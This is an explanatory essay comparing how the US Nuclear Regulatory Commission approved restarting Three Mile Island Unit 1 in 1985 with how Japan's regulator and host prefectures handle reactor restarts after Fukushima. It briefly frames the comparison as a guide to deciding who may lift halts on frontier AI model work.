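# Nuclear reactor restart approvals after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and what they suggest for resuming frontier AI work

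## Two shutdowns and the question of who may end one

In the aftermath of a nuclear accident, a restart means returning a licensed reactor to operation after it stayed shut because a different reactor had failed. The United States had to decide whether to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after the 1979 accident ruined the one next to it. Japan has had to make that decision for dozens of reactors since the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, after which every reactor in the country went offline. The two countries differed in who had the authority to end the shutdown.

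Artificial intelligence has begun to raise the same problem of authority. AI developers and governments have already halted the training, use or release of some frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unless a halt is permanent, somebody must have the authority to lift it and decide on what grounds. Nuclear regulators, power companies, governors and judges have worked through that problem repeatedly since 1979, and the orders, votes and judgments they produced are public.

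### The accident at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island had two reactors, TMI-1 and TMI-2. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to TMI-2's steam generators stopped. The generators could no longer carry enough heat away from the reactor core, so the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure rose in the loop of water that cools the core. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, describes what followed in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The control-room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. They had no gauge for the water level over the core and judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank on the same loop. When that tank was at risk of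 filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and partly melted.

Very little radiation escaped, but public fear and distrust grew. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above natural background, while a chest X-ray delivers about 6. It also cites investigations by Columbia University, the University of Pittsburgh and others that found negligible effects on physical health.

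TMI-1 was not involved in the accident. Its operator, Metropolitan Edison, had already shut it for refuelling and routine maintenance, and would normally have restarted it when the work was done. But in July 1979 the NRC ordered the company to keep it shut until the agency had held a public hearing and found "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could run without endangering public health and safety. *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985), the Third Circuit federal appeals court's judgment reviewing the restart, recounts this history. The NRC was concerned about TMI-1 partly because the same company had run both units, and it wanted to know whether the company's managers could operate one safely while cleaning up the other. The commissioners lifted the order on 29 May 1985, nearly six years after imposing it.

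### Fukushima Daiichi and the emptying of Japan's grid

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan and the tsunami it caused killed more than 15,000 people. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running at the time. The earthquake damaged the power lines into the site, and the tsunami wrecked much of the safety equipment there. The operators lost almost all electricity and with it the means of cooling the reactors. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and the containment vessels, the shells meant to hold radioactive material in, failed. Hydrogen exploded in three of the reactor buildings. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that more than 100,000 people were evacuated because of the radioactive releases and that many still could not go home four years later.

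What happened to Japan's other reactors depended as much on the causes of the accident as on the damage. Yukiya Amano, then director general of the IAEA, said a major factor was the widespread belief in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Operators held that belief, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had made trial calculations that gave flood levels close to those of March 2011, but it was still evaluating them and had added no further protection when the tsunami struck. Several public bodies shared regulation, and the IAEA found that it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions on a safety problem. Doubts in Japan extended to the people who had certified every plant in the country, whereas at Three Mile Island they had centred on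 one company and one site, though the NRC did tighten its rules for the whole industry.

Japan's reactors shut down gradually after the Fukushima accident. Before it, 54 reactors had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Each had to stop every 13 to 18 months for a routine safety inspection, as World Nuclear News' *Last Japanese reactor in outage* explains. After the accident, the government also required "stress tests", a two-phase check of how well a plant would withstand extreme events, and power companies had to carry out the first phase during the routine outage. The reactors therefore shut down roughly on their usual schedule, and stayed shut because nobody gave final approval to restart them.

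By late February 2012, Takahama 3 had stopped and only two reactors in Japan were still running, according to World Nuclear News' *Last Kansai reactor goes off line* (2012). Unit 6 at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant went offline in March. Technicians shut down the other, Tomari 3 in Hokkaido, on 5 May, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970, according to AFP's *Japan switches off final nuclear reactor* (2012).

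In May 2012 World Nuclear News put the cost of the extra fossil fuel imports during Japan's shutdown at about $40 billion a year, or $333 per inhabitant, and cited an industry forecast of a 12% electricity shortage that summer. The national government wanted to restart reactors, and its candidates were Units 3 and 4 at the Ohi plant in Fukui Prefecture. The regulators of the day had accepted the units' stress-test results, and Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda had announced in mid-April that they would restart. Local residents and administrations were blocking the restart, according to DW's *Nuclear power off in Japan* (2012). *What Price Nuclear Zero for Japan?* (Quintana, 2012) attributes the fall of the nuclear share to zero partly to the difficulty of obtaining local approval and partly to delay in setting up a new regulator.

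The American and Japanese shutdowns therefore differed in form from the start. A written order kept TMI-1 idle and specified what finding would end the shutdown and which body had to make it. In Japan, approval from the prime minister and regulators in the spring of 2012 was not enough to restart the Ohi plant.

### Who takes part

The operator is the company licensed to run the reactor, called the "licensee" in American documents. It makes the repairs and changes that the regulator demands, and it usually has a lot of money at stake. Restarting two units at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would raise TEPCO's earnings by an estimated 100 billion yen (about $638 million) a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors approved by regional assembly*. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami did not damage that plant, but TEPCO also ran Fukushima Daiichi. Regulators in both countries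 have therefore had to judge an operator responsible for another reactor that had melted down. In Pennsylvania the operator changed during the shutdown, when GPU Nuclear, a new subsidiary of the power group General Public Utilities, took over TMI-1 from Metropolitan Edison.

Five commissioners lead the NRC. The US president appoints them and the Senate confirms them, so the agency answers to voters through the federal government rather than through the state where a reactor stands. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), established in September 2012, follows the same pattern; World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* says its commission imitates the American one. Under the NRA's founding law (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012), the prime minister appoints a chair and four commissioners with the consent of both houses of parliament, and they exercise their authority independently.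 One stated aim of the law was to stop a single government organisation from both promoting and regulating nuclear energy.

The two countries' local politicians have much less in common. Pennsylvania's governor had no vote on whether TMI-1 could run. The state took part in the NRC's hearings as one party among several. When the commissioners approved the restart, it asked the Third Circuit to overturn the decision, but the court refused.

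Each of Japan's 47 prefectures, or regions, has an elected governor and assembly. Local governments, plant operators and national politicians all expect a nuclear plant to restart only after its host prefecture and municipality agree. This agreement, called local consent, is a custom that no statute requires. The Foreign Policy Association, an American non-profit, wrote in May 2012 that local authorities had no outright veto, but that Japan's consensual politics made it hard to restart a reactor without them.

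### Two questions in one decision

A restart decision involves two easily confused questions: whether the plant meets the safety standard, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable to the people who bear it. A technical sign-off is an expert body's finding that the plant meets the standard, and a political sign-off is agreement by elected officials or voters that operation may resume.

Fukushima Daiichi showed that an operator could comply with Japan's safety rules and still run a plant that a large wave would disable. Before 2011, the rules did not require operators to reassess an old plant's exposure to outside hazards such as floods, and the IAEA judged the official tsunami guidelines to be generic and brief. Better rules reduce the risk but can't eliminate it, because any standard has to assume some largest earthquake or highest wave, and a real one may be larger. Engineers can estimate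 how likely that is, but their estimate does not settle how much of the remaining risk a town should accept or what it should get in return. A family that would have to leave its home after an accident may answer differently from a ministry concerned about fuel costs.

The United States gave one federal agency, the NRC, the job of deciding both whether a plant met the standard and whether to accept the remaining risk. In Japan, the NRA makes the first decision, and in practice the host prefecture and municipality make the second.

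The American standard is "reasonable assurance". To find it, the commissioners must check that the operator has met their requirements and decide how much assurance is enough, which is a judgment about acceptable risk. The law gives them wide discretion in making that judgment. The Third Circuit, quoting earlier cases, called the system "virtually unique" in how broad a responsibility it gives the agency and how little it prescribes about how the agency should proceed.

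Japan's division of authority over restarts does not fit neatly into two parts, and Japanese officials have not always described it the same way. On 16 July 2014 the NRA approved a report that found two reactors at the Sendai plant, in the south-western prefecture of Kagoshima, compliant with its new standards. They were the first reactors to reach that stage. The agency's chair, Shunichi Tanaka, said that it had examined compliance, but "that doesn't mean I'm saying they are safe". CNIC's *News Watch 161 July/Aug. 2014*, the newsletter of a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reported the remark and added that the restart still needed local consent.

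A reporter asked Yoshihide Suga, the government's chief spokesman, about this the same afternoon, citing criticism that ministers were pushing the whole judgment onto the NRA (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary*, 2014). Suga replied that the government left safety to the NRA's expert judgment. He said that once the agency had found a plant compliant, the law left the restart decision to the operator, which should explain itself carefully to the local government. He also said that the government would "bear responsibility for safety", although by his account it made no decision about any particular plant.

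So neither Tanaka nor Suga claimed to have decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. On paper, that choice fell to the power company, which had the most to gain from restarting. In practice, the decision also depends on local consent, which can greatly affect when a reactor restarts. The NRA gave TEPCO permission for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Units 6 and 7 in December 2017, but the governor and assembly of Niigata Prefecture didn't complete local consent until December 2025. TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026 and suspended operation the next morning after an alarm, according to Nuclear News' *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). By June a reactor at the plant was operating again, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* (2026). World Nuclear News counted 14 of Japan's 33 operable reactors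 as restarted by the time of the Niigata vote, with another 11 seeking approval.

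## How the US regulator tested whether Three Mile Island Unit 1 was safe to run

An American company facing action against its reactor licence normally gets a public hearing before the action takes effect. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules let the commissioners act first when public health, safety or the public interest requires it. They did so on 2 July 1979, issuing an immediately effective order that required Metropolitan Edison to keep TMI-1 shut, with a hearing to follow. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which ended the shutdown, the commissioners acknowledged that courts regard such summary action as a "drastic procedure". They also took this to mean that they had a duty to lift the order once the reason for it had gone, and that duty became the main legal argument in the case.

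### The questions set in August 1979

The July order gave almost no reasons. Later that month, Denton (1979) sent the commissioners the technical concerns of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reactor staff in *Staff Views of Technical Areas of Concern*. On 9 August, the commissioners published their own concerns in the NRC's *Order and Notice of Hearing*.

Some of the worries were about the design. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, and the regulator's staff had found the company's plants unusually sensitive to disturbances in the secondary system, which feeds water to the steam generators and carries the steam away. The generators held relatively little water, and a failure in their water supply did not directly trigger an automatic shutdown of the reactor. The relief valve on the reactor's cooling loop opened before the reactor shut down, and it could stick open, as TMI-2's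 had. As a result, the control-room operators had to do a lot quickly whenever something went wrong.

The regulator also had concerns specific to the site. It worried that the damaged Unit 2 or its cleanup might interfere with Unit 1, and that Metropolitan Edison might not have the managers and engineers to run one reactor while decontaminating the other. Its staff had also found deficiencies in the emergency plans and operating procedures.

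Denton turned these concerns into eight short-term actions, which the company had to complete before restart, and four long-term ones, on which it had to show reasonable progress. The short-term list included:

- an automatic reactor trip on loss of the main water supply to the steam generators
- retraining and re-examination of every reactor operator assigned to the control room
- separation of TMI-1's ventilation and radioactive-liquid pipes from TMI-2's
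- proof that the company had the management, and the money, to run the plant safely.

The long-term list included studying how the plant's integrated control system could fail and extending emergency arrangements to ten miles around the site.

The commissioners asked a Licensing Board, a panel that hears evidence much as a trial court does, whether the actions on Denton's lists were "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance of safety. A party could therefore argue that an action was unnecessary or that the lists were too short. The company still knew within six weeks of the shutdown roughly what it had to do to restart the reactor.

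### The boards and the two reviews

The Licensing Board was chaired by Ivan Smith, a lawyer, and its other two members, Walter Jordan and Linda Little, were scientists. The commissioners told it to hold its hearings near the plant and to try to schedule some sessions in the evening or at weekends so that the public could attend. Anyone whose interests the decision might affect could apply to become a party. Thirteen parties took part, including the state of Pennsylvania, a local group called Three Mile Island Alert, a couple named Norman and Marjorie Aamodt, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a non-profit that campaigned on nuclear safety. They could cross-examine the company's witnesses and present their own evidence.

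The NRC's staff were also a party to the hearing. They had drafted the list of actions, argued their own position at the hearing, and then certified whether the company had done the work. This made full use of the agency's engineers, but it also made them judges of questions on which they had already taken a side, and UCS later objected to that.

The commissioners originally planned to hear appeals from the Licensing Board themselves. In 1981, as the case grew more complex, they decided that an Appeal Board would hear those appeals before they did.

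Appeals can take years, and under an ordinary procedure TMI-1 would have stayed shut through all of them. The commissioners therefore set up a second review, the effectiveness review, to run alongside the appeals. The appeals would settle whether the Licensing Board had decided each issue correctly, while the commissioners would use the effectiveness review to decide only whether the plant had to stay shut in the meantime. They gave themselves 35 days to decide once the Board had authorised a restart and the staff had certified the short-term actions.

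The regulator expected the effectiveness review to be quick and to finish long before the appeals, but it finished after nearly all of them. By May 1985 the appeals had resolved every issue except two, both about the company's management, so the regulator only had to decide in the review whether those two justified keeping the plant shut.

### The duty to lift the order

The commissioners relied on a rule that legally required them to lift an immediately effective order once they had adequately resolved the concerns behind it, whatever the Licensing Board had most recently decided. They took the rule from court rulings in disputes between airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, and had announced in 1981 that they would apply it to TMI-1.

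This meant that unresolved concerns would keep the order in force, but the commissioners could not keep the plant shut for any other reason. They wrote that economics had no part in the decision, and that they could not act on a local referendum against restart, because Congress had told them to judge only whether a plant met their safety requirements.

One of the two open issues was training. The Licensing Board had found the company's programme adequate on 3 May 1985, but an appeal was still pending. The other was the accuracy of a mailgram, a kind of telegram, that Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company, had sent to a congressman in May 1979. In it, Dieckamp denied that anyone had withheld information during the accident. The Board had heard the evidence on this issue but had not ruled.

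The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the commissioners could not lift the August 1979 shutdown order until the Licensing Board had found for the company on every issue. It had good grounds, because the commissioners had determined in the order that hearing, decision and review of the issues bearing on restart "must be completed prior to any Commission Order lifting the suspension". A later passage supports the opposite reading, since it provides that the commissioners "shall" lift the shutdown if health, safety or the public interest no longer requires it. But even that passage is premised on the Licensing Board having already authorised a restart.

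On the wording alone, then, UCS had the better case, and the commissioners came close to admitting it. They wrote that they had originally expected to consider restart only after a favourable Board decision, but had not foreseen that the proceeding would take more than five years, or that a single issue with little bearing on safety would be left over. They also pointed to their 1981 statement as fair warning. It is awkward for a regulator to loosen its own conditions for restart partway through, but the alternative was to keep the reactor shut while waiting for an answer that would not have changed the result. The commissioners had already concluded that they would not shut the plant again even if Dieckamp, who no longer had day-to-day responsibility for it, was found to have done wrong.

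A week before the vote, Weiss (1985) raised a narrower objection on UCS's behalf in *Statement of Ellyn R. Weiss*, telling the commissioners that restart would be unlawful. In its training decision, the Board had ordered the company to start evaluating its operators on the job but had let this wait until after restart. Weiss argued that the 1979 order still required a finding of reasonable progress on postponed items, and that there had been no progress because the company hadn't even submitted a plan. The company submitted one on 28 May, the day before the vote, and the commissioners counted that as reasonable progress.

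No judge clearly settled the dispute over the duty to lift the shutdown order. When opponents challenged the restart, the Third Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that a favourable Board decision was required, then found that the Licensing Board had already made one on management integrity. The Appeal Board had wanted more hearings on that subject, but the commissioners had overruled it, so the Licensing Board's original finding stood. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the commissioners could have acted without a favourable decision.

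Weiss also made a broader complaint that the commissioners had never seriously considered refusing a restart. The design of the effectiveness review gives this some support. A refusal to lift the order could only mean "not yet", because the company could fix the problem and try again. A final refusal would have meant revoking the licence, a different legal step. The Aamodts had asked for revocation in October 1983, and the commissioners turned them down in a footnote to the order that let the plant restart.

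### What the reviews found about the plant

On 14 December 1981 the Licensing Board ruled in the company's favour on plant design, separation from TMI-2 and emergency planning, provided that the company corrected various deficiencies. The Appeal Board upheld the design findings in 1983. The commissioners then took up five points from that decision themselves and in July 1984 resolved four of them on the existing evidence.

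In its technical review, the NRC judged whether TMI-1 was safe enough mostly by comparing it with reactors that were already operating. Frederick Bernthal, one of the commissioners, explained in separate views attached to the 1985 order that a particular plant's safety can only be judged against the standards accepted at others. Most of TMI-1's problems were common to any reactor of its type, and in his view it met or exceeded what the NRC required at 93 other plants.

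The Board was satisfied that the cleanup of TMI-2 would not interfere with TMI-1 if the company met four conditions, and no party appealed. Pennsylvania later returned to the issue, pointing out that the commissioners themselves had warned a Senate subcommittee in March 1982 that TMI-2's containment and equipment might slowly degrade. The commissioners replied that the two units were almost completely separate, that eleven professionals at an NRC office on the island were monitoring TMI-2, and that they would shut down TMI-1 if TMI-2 got worse.

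Emergency planning took longer. The Appeal Board modified the Licensing Board's findings in 1982. In September 1983 the commissioners judged the plans adequate, but reinstated the Licensing Board's condition on staffing the off-site emergency facility. Test exercises had revealed several serious deficiencies, which the company and local authorities had to correct, and the staff certified compliance with the last of the emergency conditions only in April 1985.

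#### The corroded tubes

The most serious technical problem arose while the reactor was shut down, so nobody could have listed it in August 1979. In late 1981, after a test that heated the plant without running the reactor, the company found cracks in many of the thousands of thin metal tubes in its steam generators. Hot water from the reactor flows through these tubes and boils the clean water around them, and the tube walls keep the radioactive water separate from the clean water. Thiosulfate, a sulphur compound, had got into the cooling water and corroded the tubes.

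The commissioners ruled in 1982 that the company had to resolve the problem with the steam generator tubes before restart, but they dealt with it in a separate case. The staff described the repair in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on TMI-1 Steam Generator and Other Plant Matters* (1985). The company expanded about 30,000 tubes so that they gripped the steel plates holding their ends, and it plugged the tubes it could not repair. Seven plugs then came out, one from the top of a generator and six from the bottom. Workers had tightened the plugs through a universal joint and measured the force on the wrong side of it, so the plugs near the outer edge had never been tight. The company re-tightened more than a thousand plugs and found several hundred loose. The staff believed that the missing plugs, each about three and a half inches long, were at the bottom of the reactor vessel,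 and they concluded from their analysis that the plugs would do no harm there.

A routine inspection in late 1984 found more than 300 further tubes with defects deeper than 40% of the wall, the limit in TMI-1's licence. The staff thought the damage dated from 1981 and had only now become detectable, rather than that the corrosion had restarted. The inspection method, eddy-current testing, detects missing metal, and this kind of corrosion runs between the metal's grains and removes almost none until grains start to fall out. Laboratory tests supported this view, as sample tubes kept in similar water showed no further change. By April 1985 the company had plugged 1,542 tubes in all, about one in twenty, and leakage was below 1.5 gallons an hour.

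This was enough for Bernthal, who said technical experts agreed almost universally that the repair had restored the generators to their licensed condition. James Asselstine, the commissioner who voted against restart, doubted that the corrosion was over. The case for the repair was strong for the known damage but weaker for any undetected damage, because the staff had told the commissioners that this type of defect was hard to find.

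#### Radiation-proofing

The fifth design point was whether certain electrical equipment would still work in the radiation of a serious accident. In July 1984 the commissioners told the staff to certify that it would. Weiss recalled that the staff had been given two weeks, but certification took ten months and came on 24 May 1985, five days before the vote. UCS, which had raised the issue at the hearing, said it hadn't received the staff's data and claimed a right to see and comment on it. The commissioners replied that certification was not part of the hearing.

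### How eleven months became nearly six years

*TMI-1 Order* (Bickwit, 1979), a draft that the general counsel of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to the commissioners in August 1979, included a tentative timetable. Hearings would begin 180 days after the order was published and last 60 days, and the Licensing Board would decide on day 335. A resident of Washington State had already written to President Carter to complain about a proposed two-year delay. The NRC answered that public participation was vital to the decision.

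The figures below come mainly from the Third Circuit's judgment.

| | Planned in 1979 | Outcome by 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of hearings | 60 | 155 |
| Time to the Licensing Board's decision | about 11 months | four partial decisions by May 1985, one issue still open |
| Length of the record | no estimate | over 100,000 pages |
| Conditions on restart | 8 short-term and 4 long-term actions proposed | 155 |
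| Length of the shutdown order | no fixed limit | nearly 5 years and 11 months |

The record included about 33,000 pages of transcript. The boards and the commissioners published 1,500 pages of opinions, and the commissioners issued more than 26 substantive orders. Thousands of people who were not parties also sent in or delivered statements.

The hearings explain only part of the delay. The Licensing Board had answered the main technical questions by December 1981, 28 months after the August order. That was well over twice the planned time, but less than half of the eventual total. Two things filled most of the remaining three and a half years. One was the repair of the steam generators, which Asselstine described in May 1985 as only recently finished. Faster hearings would not have prevented the tube damage found in 1982. The other was a series of discoveries about the company, including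 cheating in operators' exams and falsified leak records, which repeatedly reopened a question the Board thought it had settled.

The hearings also changed the result. The Third Circuit credited the outside parties with an active and constructive part in shaping the 155 conditions. But the process had no natural end, and the commissioners imposed one in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) of 25 February, a separate decision from the May one with the same title. They would reopen the record only for new evidence that was timely, raised a significant safety issue and might have changed the Board's decision. They judged that none of the remaining allegations met this test. As a matter of policy, they let the Board finish its work on training and the mailgram, and they left the decision on restart for later.

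### The vote and the return to power

On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to lift the order. None of the five commissioners who had issued it in 1979 was still in office. Bernthal voted with the majority because he thought the plant was ready, but he would have held more hearings for the sake of public confidence. He called the decision the most visible failure so far of the commission's ability to decide as a group.

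Because TMI-1 had been idle for six years, the commissioners' order required the company to submit a schedule for raising power gradually, with hold points where it had to pass a check before going further. The NRC's staff had to approve the schedule before the reactor started. They also had to monitor the plant more closely than usual during start-up and for as long afterwards as they thought necessary, and to carry out full appraisals after six and twelve months of operation. The appraisals would cover maintenance, training, fire protection and emergency preparedness, among other areas, and the public would receive the reports.

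In December 1983 the staff had proposed a stricter plan to hold the reactor at 25% of full power, with NRC inspectors present around the clock, until the staff had reported on its performance and seen the company's new safety committee and quality checks at work. Nobody else who commented liked the 25% limit. The company said that running at 40–45% would reveal more about the plant and give its operators better experience. UCS said that 5% would serve the same purpose, and that an accident at 25% could still release more radiation than the rules allowed.

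The staff had proposed the limit partly because they doubted the integrity of the people who would run the plant. The commissioners rejected it because they had now found the new operator, GPU Nuclear, fit to run the plant, and they thought a gradual rise in power was enough to address the effect of six idle years on equipment and crew. The staff had not repeated the proposal in their recent filings. Bernthal wrote that NRC staff would still inspect the plant around the clock while power was rising.

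Asselstine still wanted the plant held at 25% power for at least six months. He argued that lower power would give the operators more time to respond if something went wrong, and would let the NRC assess the company under real operating conditions. Under his plan, the commissioners would have had to vote again to approve any increase after the six months, using evidence from a running reactor. Under the majority's scheme, the staff alone approved the hold points. The other parties had no say in them because the commissioners treated the schedule as a response to the long shutdown, not to any issue contested at the hearing.

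Opponents had already asked for a delay to go to court. When the commissioners refused a general stay, they considered money, which they had excluded from the restart decision itself. The company estimated that each further month of shutdown would cost its customers $6.7 million. But the commissioners allowed a short pause if anyone asked a court for a stay by 3 June. In that case, the company could not start a chain reaction before noon on 11 June. On the company's schedule, the reactor would then reach sustained full power at least 99 days after the restart order.

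## How Japan's regulator reviews a reactor for restart

The American commissioners closed TMI-1 with a written order and accepted a duty to lift it once the reasons for it no longer applied, but nobody in Japan signed an order closing the country's reactors after Fukushima. Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for example, stopped for a routine inspection on 23 August 2011, and Niigata Prefecture still listed that inspection as under way in October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

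### A shutdown that nobody ordered

Three ministers announced the stress tests in July 2011. No statute required the tests, but the companies complied. Hamaoka, a plant on the Pacific coast where a very large earthquake is expected, came closest to an official closure, but Chubu Electric Power shut the reactors there in 2011 at the government's request, as Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) recounts.

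The legal basis for keeping reactors shut came later. Before the accident, Japanese regulators could not apply new rules to reactors they had already licensed, and they let companies decide what precautions to take against severe accidents. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) lists both among the failings identified by the Fukushima investigations. In June 2012 parliament amended the law so that regulators could apply new safety rules to existing reactors, which is called back-fitting. The new standards took effect on 8 July 2013, more than two years after the accident. From then on, a company had to show that an idle reactor met them before running it again.

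Back-fitting put the burden of acting on the company. At TMI-1 the commissioners had to justify keeping their order in force, whereas in Japan a company must apply, and its reactor stays shut until the NRA is satisfied. The agency has no order to lift and no binding deadline to meet, so a slow review costs the company money but breaks no rule. Japanese companies also knew less about what they would have to do. Metropolitan Edison received a list of twelve actions written for its own site within six weeks. Japanese companies waited more than two years for general rules and then had to work out what those rules required at each plant.

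### Ohi, 2012: ministers decide

By the spring of 2012, Japan's old reactor safety rules had lost credibility and new ones had not yet been written. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Prime Minister Noda and three other ministers therefore decided themselves whether to restart Ohi 3 and 4. On 6 April they adopted provisional safety criteria, and a week later they announced that the two reactors met them. One criterion required only a plan and timetable for further improvements, so the operator, Kansai Electric Power, could restart the reactors before it had built everything it had promised.

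Noda argued on television on 8 June that Japanese society could not survive with all its reactors idle. The four ministers authorised the restart on 16 June, after the town and the prefecture agreed, and Unit 3 started on 1 July. World Nuclear News' *Japan readies for restarts* later described the two units as running on special permission because of the power situation.

The ministers had approved the restart in about ten weeks, judging the plant's safety and the country's need for electricity together, which the American commissioners had said they could not lawfully do. They had written the safety test only days before announcing that the reactors had passed it, though that doesn't prove the reactors were unsafe. When the NRA took over, it compared the reactors with its forthcoming standards and let them run until their next routine outages, in September 2013. They then had to go through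 the full review like any other reactor, and did not run again until the spring of 2018.

### What the NRA decides

Parliament created the NRA to take safety decisions away from the people who had made the Ohi decision. It attached the agency to the environment ministry rather than the industry ministry, gave the five commissioners five-year terms, and restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. It also deleted the "planned use of nuclear energy" from the reactor law's objectives and permit criteria, so a shortage of electricity is no longer a ground for approving a reactor.

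The agency checks compliance with the standards and leaves the decision to restart to the company and the local authorities. It does not ordinarily investigate whether a company deserves trust, but it did so for TEPCO.

Evacuation plans also fall outside the review. The NRA writes national guidelines for nuclear emergencies, and it extended the area that needs a plan to about 30 kilometres around a plant. Prefectures and municipalities write the plans themselves, with help from the national government, and the NRA can approve a reactor without judging whether people nearby could evacuate. By contrast, the company that ran TMI-1 could not restart it until the regulator's staff had certified compliance with the emergency-planning conditions. Local politicians in Japan therefore have to judge safety as well as acceptable risk, with fewer engineers than the NRA to help them.

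### The standards of 2013

The NRA based its new standards on the assumption that a severe accident could happen at any time. The older rules required companies to show that no single failure would damage the core. At Fukushima Daiichi one wave disabled several layers of protection, so the NRA concentrated on "common causes", single events that can knock out all of a plant's safety equipment at once. A company now has to assess volcanoes within 160 kilometres, as well as tornadoes and forest fires, and protect the plant against a tsunami larger than the largest on record. The company must also survey the ground under the site in three dimensions, because layers of rock can amplify an earthquake.

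The rules on electricity supply show how much changed:

| Supply | Before 2013 | Since 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines from the grid | two, which could depend on the same source | two independent lines |
| Alternating current on site | two fixed generators | three fixed and two mobile sources, with fuel for seven days |
| Batteries | one fixed system lasting 30 minutes | two fixed systems and one mobile, each lasting 24 hours |

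The test for geological faults is stricter. A company may not put its most important safety buildings on ground where an active fault reaches the surface, because nobody can reliably predict how far such a fault will shift. The Nuclear Regulation Authority treats a fault as active unless the company can rule out movement in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Where the rock layers of that age are missing or unclear, the company has to look back about 400,000 years.

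Much of the rulebook sets a required result and leaves the method to the company. Each company estimates the strongest earthquake shaking its site could suffer, designs the plant to withstand it, and defends both the estimate and the design to the NRA. This approach suits a country whose sites differ greatly, but it means the review starts from the applicant's own data.

The agency wrote all this in under ten months, while dealing with the wrecked reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. It held open meetings, heard from the companies, and twice invited public comment. It acknowledged that it had worked under "strict time constraints" and said it would have to keep revising the result.

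### From application to full power at Sendai 1

Kyushu Electric Power applied for the two Sendai reactors on 8 July 2013, the day the standards took effect. Unit 1 became the first reactor to restart under them. A company has to obtain three approvals and then pass inspections of the finished work.

| Step | What the NRA examines | Date for Sendai 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to change the reactor installation | the basic design, and the earthquakes and other hazards it must withstand | 10 September 2014 |
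| Approval of the construction plan | the detailed design and the calculations behind it | 18 March 2015 |
| Approval of the operating rules | staffing, procedures and emergency response | 27 May 2015 |
| Pre-use inspections | whether the equipment matches the approved plan and works | 30 March to 10 September 2015 |

The first step involves the hardest arguments, because the company and the agency have to agree on the hazards before anyone can finish the design. In March 2014, the NRA gave Kyushu Electric's Sendai plant priority over other applicants' plants, after the company raised its estimate of the strongest shaking from 540 to 620 gal, a unit of ground acceleration (gravity is about 980). The NRA published its draft findings in July 2014 and received about 17,800 public comments over a month.

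Members of the public could submit written comments, but they could not question the company's witnesses as the parties did at the TMI-1 hearings. This made the Japanese procedure quicker, but it also meant that outsiders with technical knowledge could not force the company or the agency's staff to answer questions under oath.

The reactor started on 11 August 2015, before the inspections had finished, because the last checks require a running reactor. These checks work as a hold point because commercial operation could begin only after the plant had passed them at full power. The regulator's staff had also supervised the rise to full power at TMI-1, but the commissioners had to add that arrangement to their order, while in Japan it is an ordinary part of the procedure.

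The process took longer than expected. In June 2013, senior NRA officials said each review would take at least half a year, and companies were preparing to apply for as many as 12 reactors in the first month, according to The Japan Times' *NRA makes new reactor safety regimen official* (2013). Claims Journal's *Japan Formally OKs New Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2013) said plants could reopen later that year or early the next. Sendai 1, the quickest, took 14 months to get its first approval and 25 to start.

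Later applicants have found that building work can take longer than the review. The NRA gave Tokai 2, north-east of Tokyo, its first approval in 2018. In 2023 the owner, Japan Atomic Power, found gaps in the concrete of a seawall foundation and had to change the design. On 30 October 2026 the company told the agency that the safety works would finish in February 2029 instead of December 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ* (2026).

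### Tsuruga 2: the first refusal

The NRA refused to approve a reactor for the first time on 13 November 2024. The reactor, Tsuruga 2 in Fukui Prefecture, also belongs to Japan Atomic Power. An expert panel had concluded in 2013 that a fault under the reactor building was active. The company disagreed and applied for a review in November 2015.

The argument came to centre on whether another fault, about 300 metres north of the building, was active and whether it continued under the reactor. The NRA decided that the company's evidence could not rule out either possibility, which was enough for a refusal under the 2013 standards. If the agency had needed to prove that the ground would move, the case would probably still be unresolved, because the rock at such a site may never provide clear evidence either way.

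The case still took nine years, partly because of the company's conduct. In 2020 the NRA discovered that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples in the review documents. The agency suspended the review twice over the quality of the company's data. It later refused to wait for more surveys the company wanted to do.

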